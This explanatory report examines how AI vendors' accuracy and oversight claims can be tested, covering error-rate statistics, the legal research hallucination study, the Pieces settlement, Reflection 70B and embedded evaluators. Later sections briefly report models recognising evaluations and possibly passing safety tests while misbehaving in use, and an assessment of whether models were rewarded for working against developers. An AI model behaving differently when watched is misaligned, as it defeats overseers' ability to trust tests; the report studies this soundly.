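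Each version also needs several runs, because the same recipe gives slightly different results each time. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and the developer does three runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 points. A measured gap of 1.5 points could then be due to chance, and finding no gap would not rule out a real difference of that size. People should compare the finished models without knowing which is which. If their preferences split evenly, it takes about 2,400 comparisons to rule out a win rate below 48% for the version without human data.

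Testing a claim about oversight also requires comparing the system alone with the system plus a competent reviewer. Testers count the errors the reviewer corrects and the errors the reviewer introduces. They also have to plant errors, because serious ones may be too rare to occur during the test. If an unsupervised agent does serious damage an average of once in 10,000 actions, there is about a 90% chance that none will occur in a trial of 1,000 actions.

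### What zero errors can show

If testers check 300 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. An error rate of 1% would produce a clean sample of that size only about 5% of the time. A product that answers a million questions a day could pass this test and still give almost 10,000 wrong answers a day.

After n cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000, a vendor therefore needs about 300,000 cases without an error. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. With one error, the vendor would need about 474,000 cases.

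These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error and that the cases are independent. If the checkers miss half of the errors, 300 apparently clean answers only support a limit of about 2%. Dependence between cases can raise the limit more. Testers who ask 30 questions about each of ten documents get 300 answers, but a system that misreads a document may answer many of the questions about it wrongly. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same document, the 300 answers provide as much evidence as about 44 independent ones, and the limit rises to around 7%.

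### Correcting an AI grader

Few vendors will pay for 14 years of checking, so most use an AI grader. Grading more answers doesn't reduce the grader's errors, but people can correct for them by checking a sample. Xia and colleagues did something similar when they used a few human labels to correct many AI ones.

Suppose the grader flags 4% of 10,000 answers as false. People then check 500 other answers, chosen at random from the same kind of use. The grader flags about 4.5% of these, but people find errors in 6%. The grader's rate is 1.5 points too low on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate is

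4.0% + (6.0% − 4.5%) = 5.5%

The uncertainty depends on how often the grader and the people disagree about individual answers. If people find errors in about 2.5% of answers that the grader passed, and reject its complaint about another 1%, the standard error is

√(0.0384/10,000 + 0.0348/500) ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86 percentage points. The first term comes from the grader's flags and the second from the disagreements. The 95% range is about 3.8% to 7.2%.

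The grader alone would give 4%, plus or minus 0.4 points, but that estimate is probably wrong despite its narrow margin. The 500 human checks alone would give 6%, plus or minus 2.1 points, and adding the 10,000 AI grades narrows that margin only to 1.7 points. If the grader and the human checkers disagreed on 6% of answers, the corrected margin would be about 2.2 points, and the testers would do better to use the human checks alone. At the original rate of disagreement, checking 2,000 answers by hand would cut the margin to 0.9 points. The number of human checks limits the precision here, so a vendor that reports a rate from a million AI-graded answers should also say how many of them a person read.

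### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

The best public test of such a claim concerns legal research software. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival Westlaw, had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products from the two companies, along with OpenAI's GPT-4.

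The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general legal research questions, including bar exam problems. Seventy had answers that depended on the time or jurisdiction, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly before running the test, so that it couldn't select only those the products answered badly. It then pasted each question into each product by hand.

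An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. A refusal, or a correct answer without citations for its main points, counted as incomplete. A fourth labeller, who hadn't discussed the answers with the first three, regraded 48 of them and agreed with the original grades on 41, or 85.4%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

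| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, out of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

(The last column follows from the others.)

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for a rate of 17% and 6.5 points for a rate of 33%, which is small enough to rule out "nearly zero" for these questions. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no access to legal documents, so retrieval probably helped.

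Many of the errors would be hard to spot. When asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by someone else. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided in one case. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often after it had found relevant documents, so better search alone would not have been enough. Its answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been that long, with the same risk per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Length therefore explains a good part of the difference between the two products, but probably not all of it.

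### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's main tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark was about that tool, not Ask Practical Law AI, which the researchers had tested. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters similarly objected that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. The objection to the choice of product was fair, but the company had refused the team's three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. After the company granted access, the Westlaw tool turned out to have a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI.

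Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Both figures could be right if customers mostly ask easier questions. For example, a tool that is right 42% of the time on hard questions and 97% on easy ones would average 90% if 13% of questions were hard. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and weren't estimating accuracy in everyday use. Outsiders would need the company's questions and grades to check whether question difficulty explains the difference.

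LexisNexis defended its wording in a reply to Artificial Lawyer, saying that "linked" means the user can click through to the source. By that definition, the answer about Judge Wilgarten could pass, because its link leads to a real case. The company also said that its own data showed far fewer hallucinations, but it used the study in its marketing, under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. Although it advertised the absence of hallucinations, the company relied on a great deal of human feedback. It said its legal experts had rated hundreds of thousands of sample answers, which it used to tune its models.

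The products have changed since 2024, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to current versions. But the same kind of error still occurs. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court in April 2026 criticised a brief prepared with CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product. The cases in the brief were real, but it contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left the checking to his staff.

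A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), put 200 questions from law firms to three legal research products, ChatGPT and practising lawyers who weren't allowed to use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The weighted scores, which combine accuracy, sources and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. The AI products averaged higher than the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions.

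This is better evidence about oversight than most vendors offer, because it includes a human baseline. It suggests that an unaided lawyer's answer would often be worse than the product's. But nobody tested a lawyer reviewing the product's answer, which is the practice that would end if human oversight were dropped. The accuracy scores of about 80% also leave room for many errors.

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the biggest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part, and that vLex withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw, and says that at least one participant is also its customer. The questions and the blind grading were good, but a vendor that expects a poor result can keep it out of the report, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform.

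### Pieces Technologies and the Texas attorney general

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were using its products when the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. His office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) calls the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

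According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces said that software picked some of its summaries at random and a second AI compared them with the medical record to look for severe hallucinations. A doctor then reviewed and corrected the summaries it flagged. This is a sensible way to find errors but a poor way to count them, because the doctor never sees those the second AI misses. If that AI caught only one severe hallucination in ten, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 100,000. To learn how many it misses, doctors would have to read a random sample of the summaries it passed. Counting only severe hallucinations also leaves out lesser errors, whose number might matter to a busy ward.

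Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard for classifying such errors. The attorney general's announcement gives no error rate of its own, so the case doesn't establish the true rate, but it shows that a state can challenge an accuracy claim under ordinary consumer law.

Pieces paid no fine. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that when Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also warn customers about known risks and, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds, give them what they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices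 Healthcare Investigation* (2024) notes that these duties run until 2029, although Pieces can ask to end them early. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, breaking them would count under Texas law as initial evidence of a consumer-law violation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, completed two similar cases in 2025. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited independent tests that found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC said DoNotPay had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. By October 2026 the agency had also opened an investigation of the large AI laboratories, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from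 going rogue*.

### Reflection 70B

Outsiders can test a claim much faster when they can download the model. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the writing-software company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. In *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Davison quotes his claim that it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* reports that the model was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, further trained on synthetic data from the start-up Glaive.

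Within days, outside testers had failed to reproduce the scores. Artificial Analysis found that the model performed like the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it started from, so the extra training had apparently damaged it. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered testers private access to a working version. Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reports that Artificial Analysis couldn't reproduce his results with that version either.

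Shumer apologised five days after the launch, saying he had "got ahead of" himself. The following month, he acknowledged that the model had not achieved the reported benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). Glaive's founder then published a post-mortem and the materials others needed to test the model and its training. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* reports that Shumer had invested in Glaive but disclosed this only after the launch.

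The failed reproduction is strong evidence against the benchmark claim, but it doesn't show whether Shumer lied or made a mistake. It is also weak evidence about synthetic data in general, since it involved only one model with unreliable measurements. Even if Reflection had worked, it wouldn't have been an example of training without human feedback, because Meta had used people's comparisons to train Llama.

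### How true scores can mislead

A vendor can report a real score and still give the wrong impression, for example by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study led by Shivalika Singh, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the LMArena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each have a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. LMArena disputed parts of the study, but the arithmetic applies to any leaderboard where a company can withhold results.

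Faulty or leaked questions can push scores in either direction. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repairs to real software, and OpenAI helped make it in 2024 by having programmers screen an older set for bad problems. In February 2026 the company audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model may therefore fail a faulty test with a good repair, or pass it by remembering the expected one. Even after the screening and the audit, OpenAI was not willing to rely on the benchmark.

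A test score can depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models because it tests every developer's models with the same standard software. A customer who will use OpenAI's features might reasonably care more about the higher score. Quoting either score without naming the software would be misleading.

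Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but one that does could pass a safety test and still misbehave in real use. Testers can reduce this risk by building tests from real tasks and checking the system after release.

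When a developer uses one of its models to grade a newer one, as in the Claude experiment by Wen and colleagues, weaknesses the two models share can also distort the result. Magesh and colleagues graded the legal tools' answers by hand instead of using the tools to grade them.

Even a fair test may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that tests of whole systems and groups of agents have many more sources of variation than tests of a single model. This variation is a particular problem for claims about oversight, which are usually about agents.

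### Who tests, and who pays

| Tester | Usual access | Who pays | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Everything | The vendor | It chooses the questions and what to publish |
| A paid evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the vendor | It may want to be hired again |
| An independent institute | From the public product to nearly what staff can see | Often donors | The vendor can limit access and ask for redactions |
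| Academics | Usually the public product | Universities and grants | The vendor can refuse access, and products change before publication |
| A government body | Unreleased models by agreement; company records if the law allows | Taxpayers | Its powers and priorities depend on the government |

No tester in the table combines full access, independent funding and freedom to publish. The vendor knows the most about its product but has the strongest reason to keep bad results private. The legal study was free to report any result but had no access to the passages the products had passed to their models, so it had to infer why the products failed. A regulator can demand records that a professor can't, but it may publish very little of what it finds, as in Texas.

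Since September 2026 some AI laboratories have tried to combine these advantages by inviting outsiders to work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to take in such "embedded evaluators", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. At the end of the month, both companies and several others signed a White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

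Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most developed for outside evaluation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

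Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's conditions for independent evaluations include access to training and safeguards. Access to training is the most useful part for the question of human feedback, because an evaluator could use it to establish whose preferences went into a model, which Anthropic's public documents leave open. However, METR's priority is risk, and it may never investigate whose preferences were used.

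Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Payment alone doesn't rule out independence, since companies pay their financial auditors too, but auditors work under legal standards and AI evaluators have no comparable ones. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Nonprofit funding would avoid the conflict of interest but may not cover the work.

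OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone would notice if they did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

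In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He seems right about the difference, since OpenAI gives each group the resources it needs for its own assessment rather than general access. The company's relations with evaluators had also been tense. It dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, CNBC reports.

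### Promises and rules in force

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Does it require an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September; voluntary | Companies promise one, but no law enforces it |
| METR at Anthropic | Under way since October | No; Anthropic chose to allow it |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements signed; a first phase | No; OpenAI chose to allow it |
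| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general models | In force since August 2025, with EU enforcement since August 2026 | Developers must evaluate their models; the EU can also appoint experts to do so |
| California's law on frontier AI transparency | In force since January 2026 | No; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Consumer protection law | In force | No, but a claim must not deceive; Pieces may use an audit to support its figures |

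The voluntary measures give outsiders far more access than the laws do, but a company can decide not to renew an audit. The laws are harder to avoid, but the EU and California rules are mainly about severe risks from the largest models. A small company that adds a search tool to someone else's model and advertises it as free of hallucinations would usually fall outside both. Its customers can test the product themselves or rely on consumer law, which typically helps them only after they have bought it. A reasonable test for a law firm would be to give the product 300 questions the firm has already answered and have someone who doesn't want to buy it check the results.
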